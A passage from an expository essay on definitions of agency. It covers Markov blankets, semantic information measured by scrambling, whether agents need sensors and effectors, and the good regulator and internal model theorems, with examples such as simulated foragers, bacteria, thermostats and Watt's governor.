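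He then tried a thicker boundary. He held the flux fixed, along with average concentrations in a band around the organism, and measured how much information the inside still shared with the field beyond the band. For comparison, he repeated the test in places with no organism, using disks of the same size as an organism, about 21 pixels in radius.

| Width of the band | Organisms | Empty disks |
|---|---|---|
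| None (flux only) | 0.173 nats | 0.217 nats |
| 8 pixels | 0.092 nats | 0.018 nats |
| 16 pixels | 0.032 nats | −0.008 nats |
| 24 pixels | 0.000 nats | −0.006 nats |

The negative values are estimation noise. A band about one radius thick screens an organism from the field beyond it, which supports the defenders' claim that approximate blankets are common where interactions are local. Pearson denies that this screening is evidence of inference, because a band also screens an empty disk. The only thing that seems specific to organisms is that they need a thicker band.

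He also calculated a variational free energy for the organisms by fitting a simple generative model to the data. It rose before an organism divided and fell afterwards. But it was almost exactly the surprise of the boundary flux, and it closely followed a much simpler measure, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile. Nothing in the chemical equations computes either quantity. So a free energy that rises and falls in a way that seems to fit the theory isn't evidence that a system is performing inference.

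Pearson's test reduced the inside and the outside to one number each. If the outlines of the spots don't depend on those numbers, this can only hide dependence between the inside and the outside, so a fuller description would show at least as much. The result may still depend on the choice of blanket, because another boundary variable might screen the inside from the outside better than the ones he tried. He also studied only one chemical system under one set of conditions, and its equations contain no noise, whereas Friston's derivation assumes random fluctuations.

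Pearson also tested single instants, so his results don't count against the path-based version, which would be easy to satisfy in this model. Without noise, a region's starting state and the full history of the concentrations along its edge determine everything that happens inside, so the outside can add no further information. But this is just as true of an empty disk. In Pearson's simulation, the thin boundaries he tried don't screen off the inside from the outside at a single instant, and the kinds of blanket that do aren't specific to organisms.

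### The price of a free choice

Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid these problems because scrambling requires only a system and an environment. But their results depend on where the boundary between the two is drawn. Suppose food is equally likely to be in either of two places, and an agent carries a note with the correct location. It reads the note in its first step, goes to the food and eats. Without the information, it would starve half the time.

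| Boundary | Stored semantic information | Observed semantic information |
|---|---|---|
| Note inside the system, food outside | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Note and food both outside | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Note and food both inside | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The agent does the same thing in all three cases. If the note is part of the system, the system has the information from the start. If the note is part of the environment, the agent has to acquire the information by reading it. If the food is also part of the system, nothing relevant remains outside for the system to have information about. A critic could therefore raise the same objection to semantic information that Raja and his colleagues raise to blankets, that a researcher can get a desired result by choosing the boundary afterwards.

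Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose searching for the boundary that maximizes semantic information, but no one appears to have done this for a system of realistic size. Even ten elements can be divided into a system and an environment in 1,022 ways, and each division would need its own search over partial scramblings.

The free-energy principle requires a division into three parts, and ten elements can be divided this way in 55,980 ways. But a researcher can test each division for a steady-state blanket using the same recorded data, which generally don't reveal the effects of scrambling. Either search could avoid trying every possibility if someone found a good shortcut, and Beck and Ramstead's algorithm is an attempt at one for blankets.

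Some boundaries also make scrambling hard to interpret. One could apply the test to Pearson's spots by moving each spot into the surroundings of another and counting how many died. But the concentrations just inside and just outside a spot's edge are closely related, so a transplant would leave an abrupt step there. Some spots might die from that step rather than from losing useful information. The results are easier to interpret where the physical coupling across the boundary is weak, so in practice Kolchinsky and Wolpert may not be able to draw the boundary anywhere they like.

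Beck and Ramstead's algorithm could be combined with scrambling. The algorithm could propose boundaries, and scrambling could then show which of the enclosed systems need information about their surroundings to persist. The algorithm would propose a boundary around the flame on the fuse as well as the cell, so scrambling would have to tell them apart.

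## Whether an agent needs sensors and effectors

Drawing a boundary around a system doesn't explain how anything crosses it. Engineers label some parts of a robot as sensors and others as effectors, and free-energy theorists divide a Markov blanket into sensory and active states. Kolchinsky and Wolpert make no such division, which raises the question of whether a definition of agency should include sensors and effectors.

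The claim that agents need sensors and effectors could mean that every agent must have identifiable parts for sensing and acting, as a robot has a camera and wheels. It could also mean only that the system and its surroundings must influence each other in a way that matters to the system. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as it warms and breaks the heater's circuit. The strip and the room influence each other, but the same strip does both the sensing and the switching. Showing that an agent needs two-way influence therefore doesn't show that it needs separate parts for sensing and acting.

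### Observation without a sensor

Observed semantic information is the transfer entropy from the environment to a system that the system needs to stay viable. It can be calculated without specifying which parts of the system are sensors. The system's state may include eyes or receptors, but the formula does not distinguish them from other parts.

This generality makes it hard to distinguish sensing from feeding, because a meal also changes a system's state in a way that depends on the environment. If an animal's energy reserves are part of its state, the presence of food helps predict its next state even when the animal is blind and has bumped into the food by accident. Scrambling all the environment's influence would also stop the change in the animal's reserves from depending on whether it had reached food. The calculation would then combine the effect of not knowing where food is with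 the effect of not being fed properly. Separating these effects requires deciding which of the environment's influences count as sensing.

The theory requires even less of effectors. Suppose half of a population of spores have thick walls and lie in cold soil, and the other half have thin walls and lie in warm soil. Thick-walled spores overheat in warm soil, and thin-walled ones freeze in cold soil. Shuffling the spores at random would kill half of them, so their walls carry 1 bit of stored semantic information about the temperature. Yet the spores need not act on the soil, or sense it during the period in question. They would not count as agents in the literature on which Kolchinsky and Wolpert draw, where an agent must actively maintain itself. But that requirement comes from the verbal definition, not from the formula for semantic information.

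### A forager with a noisy sensor

The best-known application of the theory does include a sensor. Sowinski and colleagues simulated a forager on a square plane, 100 units on each side, with about 1,000 pieces of food scattered at random. New food keeps appearing and old food decays. The forager travels in a straight line at constant speed, detects food up to 4 units away and collects anything within 1 unit. When it detects food, it turns towards the food and keeps going until it has collected something. Each piece refills a tenth of its fuel tank, and the forager dies when the tank is empty.

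The intervention adds noise to the direction in which the forager turns. At noise level η, the forager sets off at a random angle of up to 180° × η on either side of the true direction. The transfer entropy at each detection is then

T = log₂(1/η)

A useless sensor, with η = 1, provides no information. A sensor that narrows the direction to half the circle provides 1 bit. A perfect sensor provides an infinite amount, because an exact direction takes infinitely many digits to write down.

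Sowinski and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels and used the average lifetime as the viability. As they added noise, the lifetime at first hardly changed, forming a plateau, and then fell steeply. They call the edge of the plateau the semantic threshold, and its position follows from simple geometry. The forager is sure to reach food at the limit of its detection range as long as its aim is off by no more than a certain angle, which gives the condition

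sin(πη) = r/R

where r is the collection radius and R the detection radius. With r = 1 and R = 4, the largest safe error is about 14.5°. This corresponds to a noise level of 0.080, or 3.64 bits per detection. The forager's speed and fuel consumption don't appear in the condition, and the threshold stayed in the same place when the researchers varied the speed. It also stayed put when they replaced straight-line travel with three other search strategies, including a random walk. Doubling the detection radius would raise the threshold to 4.65 bits, since more distant food requires better aim.

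Runs on the plateau lasted an average of about 750 time steps, roughly 15 times as long as a full tank lasts. For a forager that starts with half a tank and has a useless sensor, the paper's formula predicts an average lifetime of only 0.83 times as long as a full tank lasts, at the speed used in the main simulations. A faster forager would need its sensor less. According to the same formula, a forager moving at two and a half times that speed would run into food by accident often enough to live indefinitely.

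Just above the threshold, the forager always reaches its target but takes a slightly longer route. If food is 4 units away, a forager with perfect aim travels 3 units before the food comes within reach. If its aim is off by 10°, it travels 3.22 units, as if the food had been 4.22 units away. Sowinski and colleagues therefore suggest treating a forager with a slightly noisy sensor as one with a perfect sensor in a stretched world. At the threshold, food at the edge of the detection range is effectively about 4% farther away on average, and one more bit reduces this to less than 1%. They use the largest stretch to estimate a lower limit on viability, which for these values is about 96% of the lifetime with a perfect sensor. Below the threshold, the comparison fails because the forager sometimes misses its target.

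Any sensor noise lengthens the forager's journeys a little, as if the world had been stretched, so someone who knew only how long the foragers lived could not tell a slightly poor sensor from slightly sparser food. This also creates a problem for the original definition of semantic information, in which Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for the least information that leaves viability completely unchanged. Because any noise reduces viability slightly, the forager needs infinite information by that standard. The figure of 3.64 bits instead marks the point where further noise begins to do serious damage. That is a sensible threshold, but it depends on treating the small losses on the plateau as negligible.

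The noise also leaves part of the sensing intact. Even at η = 1, the forager still detects that food is nearby and locks on to a target, but then heads in a random direction. The noise doesn't interfere with eating either. The researchers scrambled only the link between the nearest food's position and the forager's direction, so they avoided confusing the effects of information with those of nutrition. They could do this because they had already decided which link was the sensor.

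### A bacterium with fewer receptors

Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, consider the forager's movement oversimplified and use an established model of how bacteria swim towards food. MC stands for molecular communication, a field in which engineers design systems that exchange chemical signals. The model contains one bacterium on a 10 × 10 grid and a food source that moves every few steps and releases nutrients into neighbouring cells. The bacterium counts the nutrients in its own cell and the surrounding ones, for a total between 0 and 9. If the count is zero or has fallen since the last step, the bacterium tumbles, moving to a random neighbouring cell. Otherwise it keeps going in the same direction. Without food, it dies after 20 steps.

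Brand and colleagues scrambled the information by capping the count. A bacterium with a cap of 4 can't distinguish four nutrients from nine. This resembles Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method of grouping environmental states that the system can no longer tell apart. Brand and colleagues used 20,000 simulations to estimate viability, the share of bacteria still alive at a given step. They also loosened the definition of semantic information to the lowest transfer entropy that kept viability within 10% of its normal value. This avoids the forager's infinite requirement, but someone has to choose the percentage.

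After 200 steps, a cap of 3 was enough when the source released one nutrient per step, and a cap of 4 was enough when it released two or three. The bacterium needed a higher cap when there was more food because, with few receptors, it reaches its maximum count too easily and can't tell when the concentration is still rising. Survival rose roughly in proportion to transfer entropy when food was scarcest, but with more food it levelled off once the bacterium had enough information.

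Brand and colleagues calculated transfer entropy from the positions of the bacterium and the nutrients, using a formula that does not include the sensor. The sensor comes in through the rule for movement and the caps on the count. They see leaving it out of the formula as an advantage, because the same calculation could compare bacteria that find food in different ways. But it also means that some of the transfer entropy may not come from sensing. A running bacterium's next position depends on its last step as well as its present position, and a bacterium that has been following the source will often have food ahead of it. The food's position may therefore help predict the next move partly because both reflect where the bacterium has been.

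The definition doesn't include a sensor, and the second study shows that one can calculate transfer entropy without giving the sensor its own variable. In practice, though, the sensor determines which interventions the researchers try. Brand and colleagues tested ten caps, and Sowinski and colleagues tested a single kind of noise, rather than searching every possible grouping of the environment's states. Another way of scrambling might preserve the same viability with less information, so the published figures are better read as upper limits on the semantic information in these models. Naming a sensor makes the calculation manageable and keeps it separate from the effects of eating, but neither study shows that an agent must have a distinct part for sensing.

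### What a successful controller has to transmit

A different approach is to specify a task and ask what any system that succeeds at it must have. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) does this for the simplest possible case, in which the environment presents one of two equally likely challenges and each calls for a different response. The challenge affects a sensor, which affects an action, which affects the outcome. In the earlier example of the agent whose food is at either A or B, the challenge is the food's location, and the agent succeeds if it ends up there.

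The proof has two steps. The challenge is worth 1 bit, because it is equally likely to be either of two things. If the outcome matches the challenge 90% of the time, someone who saw only the outcome could guess the challenge and be wrong one time in ten. A standard result called Fano's inequality then limits the remaining uncertainty to the entropy of a 90/10 split, which is 0.47 bits. The outcome must therefore share at least 0.53 bits with the challenge. The next step uses the fact that information can't increase as it passes along a chain, so every link must carry at least 0.53 bits as well. In general, with an error rate of ε below one half, the minimum is

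1 − h(ε), where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

Succeeding 60% of the time takes only 0.03 bits, while succeeding 99% of the time takes 0.92.

The minimum applies only if the challenge is unpredictable and doesn't reach the outcome by another route, and if no single response works better than chance against both challenges. LuValle and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore doesn't rule out dormancy or passive protection. A tortoise's shell works against many predators without detecting any of them, so it needs no information about which one is attacking.

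The theorem assumes that an agent has a sensor and an effector, since both are built into the chain from the start. Only the first step of the proof, which shows that the outcome must depend on the challenge, holds without them. That step applies equally to the thermostat's metal strip, where there is little point in asking how much information passes from the sensing part to the acting part. The proof therefore supports the claim that influence has to run from the environment into the system and back out, but it doesn't show that this influence has to pass through a separate sensor and effector.

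LuValle and colleagues also prove that the amount of information can't establish whether a controller succeeds. They compare a controller that responds correctly, apart from noise, with one that reverses every action. Their simulations used error rates of 10% for the sensor, 5% for the internal link between sensor and action, and 10% for the effector.

| Controller | Information carried by the internal link | Success rate |
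|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 0.71 bits | 78.8% |
| Reversed responses | 0.71 bits | 21.2% |
| Random responses | 0 bits | 50% |

The sensor and effector each carry 0.53 bits in both of the first two controllers. Without noise, every link in both would carry the full bit, yet the first controller would always succeed and the second, reversed one would always fail. The reversed controller would do better if it ignored its sensor, as would the food-avoiding agent described earlier.

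Kolchinsky and Wolpert's value of information would distinguish the two controllers if their survival depended on the task, because it would be negative for the reversed one. LuValle and colleagues propose a similar test for organisms, comparing survival with a channel intact and with it disrupted. They add that one would have to check that the disruption didn't simply injure the organism or deprive it of essential materials. This warning applies to the problem of scrambling food along with information about it.

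### Taking the senses away from a cell

López-Díaz and Gershenson make the strongest case for including sensing and response in the definition of agency. They start from a model by the biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr, in which a cell makes and assembles the very components that do this work. They add one process that turns external signals into internal ones and another that turns internal signals into responses within the cell. The cell also carries the instructions for building the machinery for both processes.

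They then remove the two added processes. The cell still makes the components it needs to go on making itself, so it is autonomous in their sense. But it can no longer adjust its exchanges with the environment to suit the circumstances, so they conclude that it isn't an agent. For example, such a cell in a broth with the right nutrients could repair its membrane and replace its enzymes, but it wouldn't change its behavior if the nutrients began to run out.

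This argument convincingly separates self-maintenance from agency, and the cell in the constant broth seems a good example of the first without the second. But part of the conclusion follows from the definition, because López-Díaz and Gershenson require an agent to regulate its relation to its environment. Someone who defined an agent as a system that actively maintains itself might still count the cell, because rebuilding a membrane takes work.

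The formal model also omits part of what the argument needs. In the joint probability distribution that López-Díaz and Gershenson derive from their diagram, the external signals don't depend on anything the cell has done, and nothing else depends on the cell's responses. Deleting sensing and response therefore leaves the equations for self-manufacture unchanged, but it also follows that sensing doesn't help the complete cell to survive. If someone scrambled the external signals, the cell would go on making itself as before, so by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's standard the signals would carry no semantic information. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that this distribution is only one admissible version of their model, and they clearly intend responses to change how the cell and its environment interact. A version that supported their conclusion would need the responses to affect the environment or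 the cell's upkeep, preferably both.

They write that an agent needs some analogue of this arrangement, in which the environment affects the agent, the agent transforms the effect internally, and the agent then acts on itself or the environment. They add that organisms need not divide the process as the diagram does, so they don't insist on distinct organs. The argument therefore supports a requirement for two-way influence much more than one for identifiable parts.

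They are stricter about where an agent's means of sensing and responding come from, requiring the agent to produce and maintain them itself. To measure this, they propose a semantic closure index, which is the share of the components connecting signals to their consequences that are both functional and maintained by the system itself. The index weights each component by its importance to viability. If a cell depended equally on three kinds of receptor, made two of them and got the third from an experimenter, it would score 2/3. A thermostat, which maintains none of its own parts, would score zero.

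Another of their proposed measures does require someone to label the parts. It averages the information that sensing gives about later action and the information that action gives about later sensing, given the system's internal state and viability. López-Díaz and Gershenson acknowledge that engineered control systems could score well, so they want to use the measure alongside evidence that the system maintains its own machinery. The measure may also miss some agents. If an animal's internal state already contains everything useful in its latest sensor reading, the reading adds nothing to a prediction of its next action, and the measure's first term is zero. López-Díaz and Gershenson present these measures as starting points for experiments.

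### Asymmetry in action

Two-way influence is very common. The wind moves a leaf, and the leaf slightly disturbs the wind, but the leaf isn't acting. An account that doesn't require identifiable sensors and effectors therefore has to explain how an agent's influence differs from the leaf's.

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for agency. An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be an active source of its interaction with them (which they call asymmetry), and regulate that activity according to norms. They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and contributes to sustaining itself as a result. This definition mentions neither sensors nor effectors, and they consider even very simple protocell-like systems to be genuine agents. Such a system might respond through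 its membrane and metabolism as a whole, without any part devoted to sensing.

The definition also covers things that aren't organisms. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk notes that the three conditions don't require an agent to be alive. She uses the enactive approach to argue that groups of people and combinations of people and machines can be autonomous agents. A group senses through its members' eyes and ears, but each member also uses them for their own purposes. If an agent had to have sensors that belong only to it, such cases would be hard to settle.

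López-Díaz and Gershenson group this definition with accounts that reduce agency to adaptive stability, which they consider too permissive. That seems unfair to the definition's wording, because a flame can be stable without regulating its coupling to anything. Their own definition is quite close to this one. Both require an autonomous system that adjusts its exchanges with the environment, but theirs also requires the adjustment to anticipate possible futures.

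One possible way to measure asymmetry is to compare how much influence flows out of a system with how much flows in. LuValle and colleagues tried this on cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to their neighbours' states and their own. They joined 210 cells in a ring and assigned one rule to a block of ten cells and another to the remaining 200. They flipped single cells and recorded how far the effects crossed the block's edge in each direction, and whether they lasted inside the block. Among 2,000 random pairs of rules, influence flowed mainly outwards in 36% and mainly inwards in 45%. The other 19% scored zero on a measure that combines lasting effects with exchange across the edge.

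None of these blocks is an agent in any ordinary sense, so a net outward flow of information isn't enough for agency. It isn't necessary either, since the controller that succeeded 78.8% of the time received and transmitted exactly the same amount of information. For one pair of rules, widening the block from six cells to twenty changed the net flow from inward to outward, although it also changed which rule governed the added cells.

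A high level of exchange doesn't identify agents any better. In one control, every cell in the ring switched on when exactly one of its two neighbours was on. The block of ten cells scored more than five times the average for the 2,000 pairs, although only the researchers' choice of boundary distinguished it from the rest of the ring.

Asymmetry in the 2009 definition must therefore concern how a system influences its surroundings, not how much. Sowinski and colleagues, for example, deliberately kept their forager's effect on the food supply tiny and counted its position as part of the forager. On this description, nearly all the influence runs from the environment to the forager, even though the forager spends its life moving about. If they had counted its position as part of the environment, as the sensorimotor loop described earlier does for the food-seeker, every step would have been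 an action on the environment. The forager does the same thing in both cases, so its agency should not depend on how a modeller classifies its position.

The forager's movements still change what happens to it next. A researcher can test whether this matters by cutting the link between a system's internal state and its movements, much as scrambling cuts the link from the environment to the system. Brand and colleagues ran a version of this test in which they held some bacteria in place but let them eat any nutrients that appeared there. These bacteria survived less often than bacteria that sensed nothing and moved at random, and only bacteria that the researchers had killed outright did worse. Moving therefore helped the bacteria survive even without any information about where the food was. Semantic information doesn't measure this benefit, because it covers only what a system gains from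 its correlations with the environment.

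## Whether every good regulator has a model

The simulated bacteria swam towards nutrients without a map, by following a rule to keep going unless the count fell or reached zero. The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby claimed that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. If they were right, a bacterium that succeeds this way must somehow be a model too. Anything that keeps itself alive is regulating something, so their claim would also make models part of any definition of agency based on self-maintenance, even one that doesn't mention them.

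### What Conant and Ashby proved

When Conant and Ashby (1970) wrote *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, designers treated model-making as one option among several. Conant and Ashby wanted to show that it was necessary. They also hoped to found a "theoretical neurology", since the brain regulates its owner's survival and so would have to model its environment.

Their setup has a system in some state S, a regulator that takes an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. They define successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as small as possible. In the example of food at A or B, S is the food's location, R is the place the agent goes to, and Z is whether it eats. An agent that picks the right place nine times in ten has an outcome entropy of 0.47 bits, and one that is always right has an entropy of zero.

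The proof first shows that all of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state lead to the same outcome. If the regulator sometimes responded to the same state in two ways, with different outcomes, moving some probability from one response to the other would make the outcomes more unequal in probability. That would lower the entropy, so the regulator couldn't have been optimal. Since the responses to each state share an outcome, we can keep one and discard the rest without changing the outcome. This leaves a rule h that assigns one action to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call the resulting regulator a model because its actions are the system's own behaviour "as seen through a mapping h".

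The theorem is much weaker than the title of Conant and Ashby's paper suggests. Suppose two equally good paths lead to A, and the agent tosses a coin to choose between them. The agent always eats, so it is optimal, but its action isn't a function of where the food is. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such regulators aren't models and call them "unnecessarily complex". As Virgo and colleagues point out, the theorem therefore covers only some good regulators.

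Even the simplest optimal regulator doesn't have to contain much of a model, because h is only a rule for responding. If there were food in both places, the rule "always go to A" would qualify, although the agent's action would then carry no information about anything. As with the viability function, low entropy doesn't guarantee a good result, since an agent that always starves has an outcome entropy of zero. The proof also lets the action depend on the system's state in any way, so the regulator never has to infer a state it can't observe, and the need to infer such states is one of the main reasons for wanting a model.

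Conant and Ashby knew how much depended on their definitions. After considering models ranging from a table-top Chartres Cathedral to a subway map, they remarked that one could "make practically any assertion one likes" and then adjust the definitions to make it true. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says their paper inspired many researchers, but that its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

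### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby thought that a regulator that waits for errors could never be perfect. If a cow reacted only to its blood temperature, the blood would have to cool before the cow generated more heat. Sensors in its skin let it react to cold air before that happens. In a 1976 paper on linear systems, Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham set out what is called the internal model principle. An error-driven controller can eventually cancel a class of disturbances exactly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them.

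Suppose a room steadily loses 2 kilowatts of heat. With a controller that supplies 1 kilowatt for every degree below the target, the room will settle 2 degrees too low, because the controller would supply nothing at the target. A better controller contains an integrator, which adds up the error over time and sets the heater's power according to the total. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and by then the heater is supplying 2 kilowatts. With no error to add, the total stays constant, as the heat loss does, so the integrator's dynamics match those of the disturbance. The controller would need an oscillator instead to cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave.

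An ordinary on/off thermostat has no integrator. *The Algorithmic Regulator* notes that the thermostat therefore lacks the model the principle requires and fails to regulate exactly, since the temperature keeps cycling around the target. But people are usually happy with a room that stays within a degree or two, and an organism only needs to stay within the range it can survive. The linear principle doesn't establish what a regulator must contain to stay within such a range.

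Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine a more abstract version that doesn't require linearity. They identify four assumptions:

1. The world consists of an environment that nothing else influences, a plant (the thing to be controlled), and a controller that observes the plant's full state.
2. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
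3. Once it is there, the controller runs on its own, and its next state no longer depends on the plant.
4. Once it is there, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

In this version, a model is a simplified system whose states change in step with those of the original. Suppose that an environment cycles through spring, summer, autumn and winter while a device alternates between states 1 and 2. If we assign spring and autumn to state 1 and summer and winter to state 2, the device models the seasons, because whenever the season changes, the device moves to the state assigned to the new season. Assigning spring and summer to state 1 and autumn and winter to state 2 wouldn't work, because state 1 would have to lead to itself after spring but to state 2 after summer.

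The first three assumptions imply that the controller models the whole system, including itself. The fourth is needed to conclude that the controller models the environment, but Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues find it hard to motivate. A heating system with two equally good settings for the same weather would violate this fourth assumption. They also regard the third assumption as strong. An animal that keeps its temperature within a safe range in a gusty wind has to keep reacting to the gusts, so it never reaches the stage where it can run on its own.

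Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues then connect such models to beliefs by reversing the assignment, so that state 1 of the device becomes the belief that it is spring or autumn, and state 2 the belief that it is summer or winter. These beliefs change as a consistent reasoner's would, so anything that is a model in the control theorist's sense also has a model in a Bayesian sense. But this reasoning is very limited, because the device ignores its observations and its beliefs never overlap. They conclude that the Bayesian notion of a model is more general.

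### A robot that is never surprised

Researchers can get a much closer copy of the environment by requiring perfect prediction instead of successful control. In *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) consider a robot whose internal state changes with each motor command. They call the robot surpriseless if its internal state always determines what it will sense, so that any two command sequences leading to the same internal state also lead to the same sensor readings. This is the extreme case of low surprise, and it involves no probabilities.

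In one of their examples, a robot can move left or right along a row of four cells, and its sensor shows green in the leftmost cell and white in the others. To predict the colour after any sequence of moves, the robot has to distinguish all four cells, even though three of them look the same. After two moves to the left, for instance, it would see green if it had started in the third cell but white if it had started in the fourth. The smallest internal system that predicts every reading has four states, connected just as the cells are. Weinstein and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an arm with three joints that feels a "click" in only one position. A robot that could always predict the click with as few internal states as possible would have an exact copy of the arm's possible positions, including the effects of any obstacles.

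Both conditions matter. A robot that stored every command it had carried out would never be surprised, but its memory would be an endless log rather than a copy of the row. And if the sensor showed white everywhere, a robot with a single internal state could predict it perfectly. More importantly, most tasks require far less than perfect prediction. A robot that only needs to reach the leftmost cell can move left at every step without knowing where it is. Weinstein and colleagues concede that their assumption is unrealistic and that the similarity it leads to is too strong for most applications. They suggest replacing it with one about surprise relevant to the agent's goals.

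### Regulators with no model in sight

The best-known apparent counterexample to Conant and Ashby is the governor that James Watt designed to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two metal balls on hinged arms. As the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and a linkage attached to the arms closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in cognitive science in 1995 as an example of control without representation. A computer doing the same job would measure the flywheel's speed and calculate from that measurement, whereas the governor has no symbols. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people resist calling the governor representational mostly because its parts work by pushing on each other.

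Virgo and colleagues cite two more examples from artificial life. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined simple vehicles with two light sensors, each wired to the motor on the opposite side. Light on the left speeds up the right wheel, so the vehicle turns towards the light, although nothing inside it resembles a map. Randall Beer evolved simulated agents that catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. He explained their behaviour by how the agent's small neural network, its body and the falling object interact over time, not by stored descriptions of shapes.

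None of these examples contradicts what Conant and Ashby proved. The position of the governor's valve roughly follows the engine's speed, so the governor comes close to being a model in their weak sense. The governor is a counterexample only to the stronger claim that a regulator must contain a model it consults.

The governor can also be described in the language of active inference. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, wrote a generative model of a steam engine and derived equations in which the governor "perceives" and "acts" by reducing its prediction error. They did not find this model in the governor's spindle, balls or linkage, and concluded that a generative model can be an implicit description for an observer rather than an internal representation. They also warned that if virtually any system can be described as minimising prediction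 error, the description may explain little about cognition.

Finding that a brain fits equations of this kind doesn't show that the brain contains the model in them, because the governor fits them too. But showing that a system works mechanically doesn't rule out describing it with these equations. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) responds that the governor is a model of its environment but doesn't have one. It proposes that the hypothesis that a system has a model is warranted if it leads to testable predictions that nobody would otherwise have made.

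### Every good regulator can be read as having a model

Virgo and colleagues try to account for the counterexamples and still prove a theorem about every good regulator. They use a deterministic version of the sensorimotor loop described at the start, where x is the agent's state and y is the environment's.

An observer first chooses a good set G, which contains the acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. It can describe the environment, like a comfortable range of room temperatures, or the agent itself, like a safe range of body temperatures. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set R with three properties:

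- it contains at least one combination;
- it lies entirely inside G;
- it is forward-closed, meaning that a system which starts in R is still in R at the next step, and therefore at every later one.

This definition requires only that the system stay within acceptable limits forever if it starts in the right place.

The beliefs come directly from the regulating set. When the agent is in state x, the observer reads it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

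ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

These beliefs are sets of possibilities rather than probabilities. To update a belief, a reasoner takes every environment state she considers possible, works out what the agent's action would do to it, and discards the resulting states that conflict with the new sensor value. The belief map ψ is consistent if the belief it assigns to the agent's next state always includes every remaining environment state. That belief may include other states too, because Virgo and colleagues allow a reasoner to forget details she no longer needs.

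The observer also reads the agent's goals from the good set G. In state x, the observer takes the agent to want the environment to be in one of the states that G pairs with x. By the main theorem, the agent is a good regulator exactly when ψ updates consistently, every belief implies that the goal is satisfied, and at least one state has a nonempty belief.

The proof matches these conditions to the properties of R one by one. A non-empty belief exists if R is non-empty, and every belief implies success if R lies inside G. For the remaining property, suppose that R is forward-closed and the agent is in state x. Any environment state that ψ assigns to x as possible forms a pair with x in R. After one step the new pair is also in R, so the new environment state is among those that ψ assigns to the agent's new state. The belief therefore never wrongly rules out an environment state. The same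 argument works in reverse, so consistent beliefs and forward-closed sets are two descriptions of the same thing.

### A thermostat, a clock and a doorstop

A small thermostat shows how this works. It has two states, "off" and "heat", and the room changes as follows at each step:

| Room now | If the thermostat is off | If the thermostat is heating |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | Cool | Overheated |
| Cool | Frozen | Warm |

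After each step the thermostat reads the new temperature and switches to "heat" if the room is cool or "off" if it is warm. The good set contains every combination in which the room is cool or warm. If the thermostat is off and the room is warm, the room cools, the thermostat switches to heat, the room warms, and the thermostat switches off again. The regulating set therefore has two members, off with warm and heat with cool. No other combination can belong to it, because a cool room freezes if the thermostat is off and a warm room overheats if the thermostat is set to heat.

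An observer can therefore read the thermostat's "off" state as the belief that the room is warm, and its "heat" state as the belief that the room is cool. These beliefs update correctly. If the room is warm and the heater is off, the room will be cool next, and the thermostat's next state will be "heat", which stands for "cool".

Suppose the thermostat is replaced with a clock that alternates between "off" and "heat" and has no working sensor. If the clock starts in the "off" state in a warm room, it goes through the same states as the thermostat, with the same regulating set and hence the same beliefs. The theorem therefore assigns the same model to a device that responds to the room and one that doesn't.

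The thermostat and the clock behave differently when something unexpected happens. Suppose that sunshine sometimes keeps a warm room warm for another step although the heater is off. The thermostat reads "warm" and stays off, but the clock switches to "heat" and overheats the room. If we include present and future weather in the environment's state, the thermostat's "off" state still stands for the belief that the room is warm, and for no belief about the weather. The clock can still count as a good regulator, but only if there is never sunshine on a step when the heater is off. Its "off" state therefore stands for the belief that the room is warm and that no such sunshine will occur. The clock has more detailed beliefs than the thermostat, even though it has no sensor, because it depends on more conditions to regulate well.

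Virgo and colleagues give an even simpler example, a doorstop, which holds a door open just by existing. It has only one state, so an observer can assign it only one belief, which amounts to "things are in one of the states where this works, and they will stay that way". The belief never changes, however complicated the environment is. They call such a model trivial and say that it isn't necessarily a good idea to take the interpretation seriously. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. Braitenberg's vehicles and Beer's agents fall somewhere in between. Virgo and colleagues therefore answer the apparent counterexamples by granting that such systems have models and adding that the models may contain very little.

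They also reject Conant and Ashby's practical lesson that, if every regulator has a model, designers should start by building one. Making a doorstop, for example, doesn't require a model of the door.

Because the good set can describe the agent's own state, the theorem implies that any system that regulates itself well can be read as having a model of its environment. This matters for theories based on persistence, since Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set might consist of all the states in which the system still exists. A rock that lasted forever could then be read as having an unchanging belief that its surroundings are of a kind that won't destroy it. But a regulating set has to keep the system within the good set forever, so a bacterium that eventually dies would strictly not qualify. To apply to real organisms, the definition would need a time limit and would also need to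 allow for chance. Virgo and colleagues say that extending their results to random systems isn't straightforward, though they expect it to be easy if one lists the possible next states without giving them probabilities.

### Three ways to read a state

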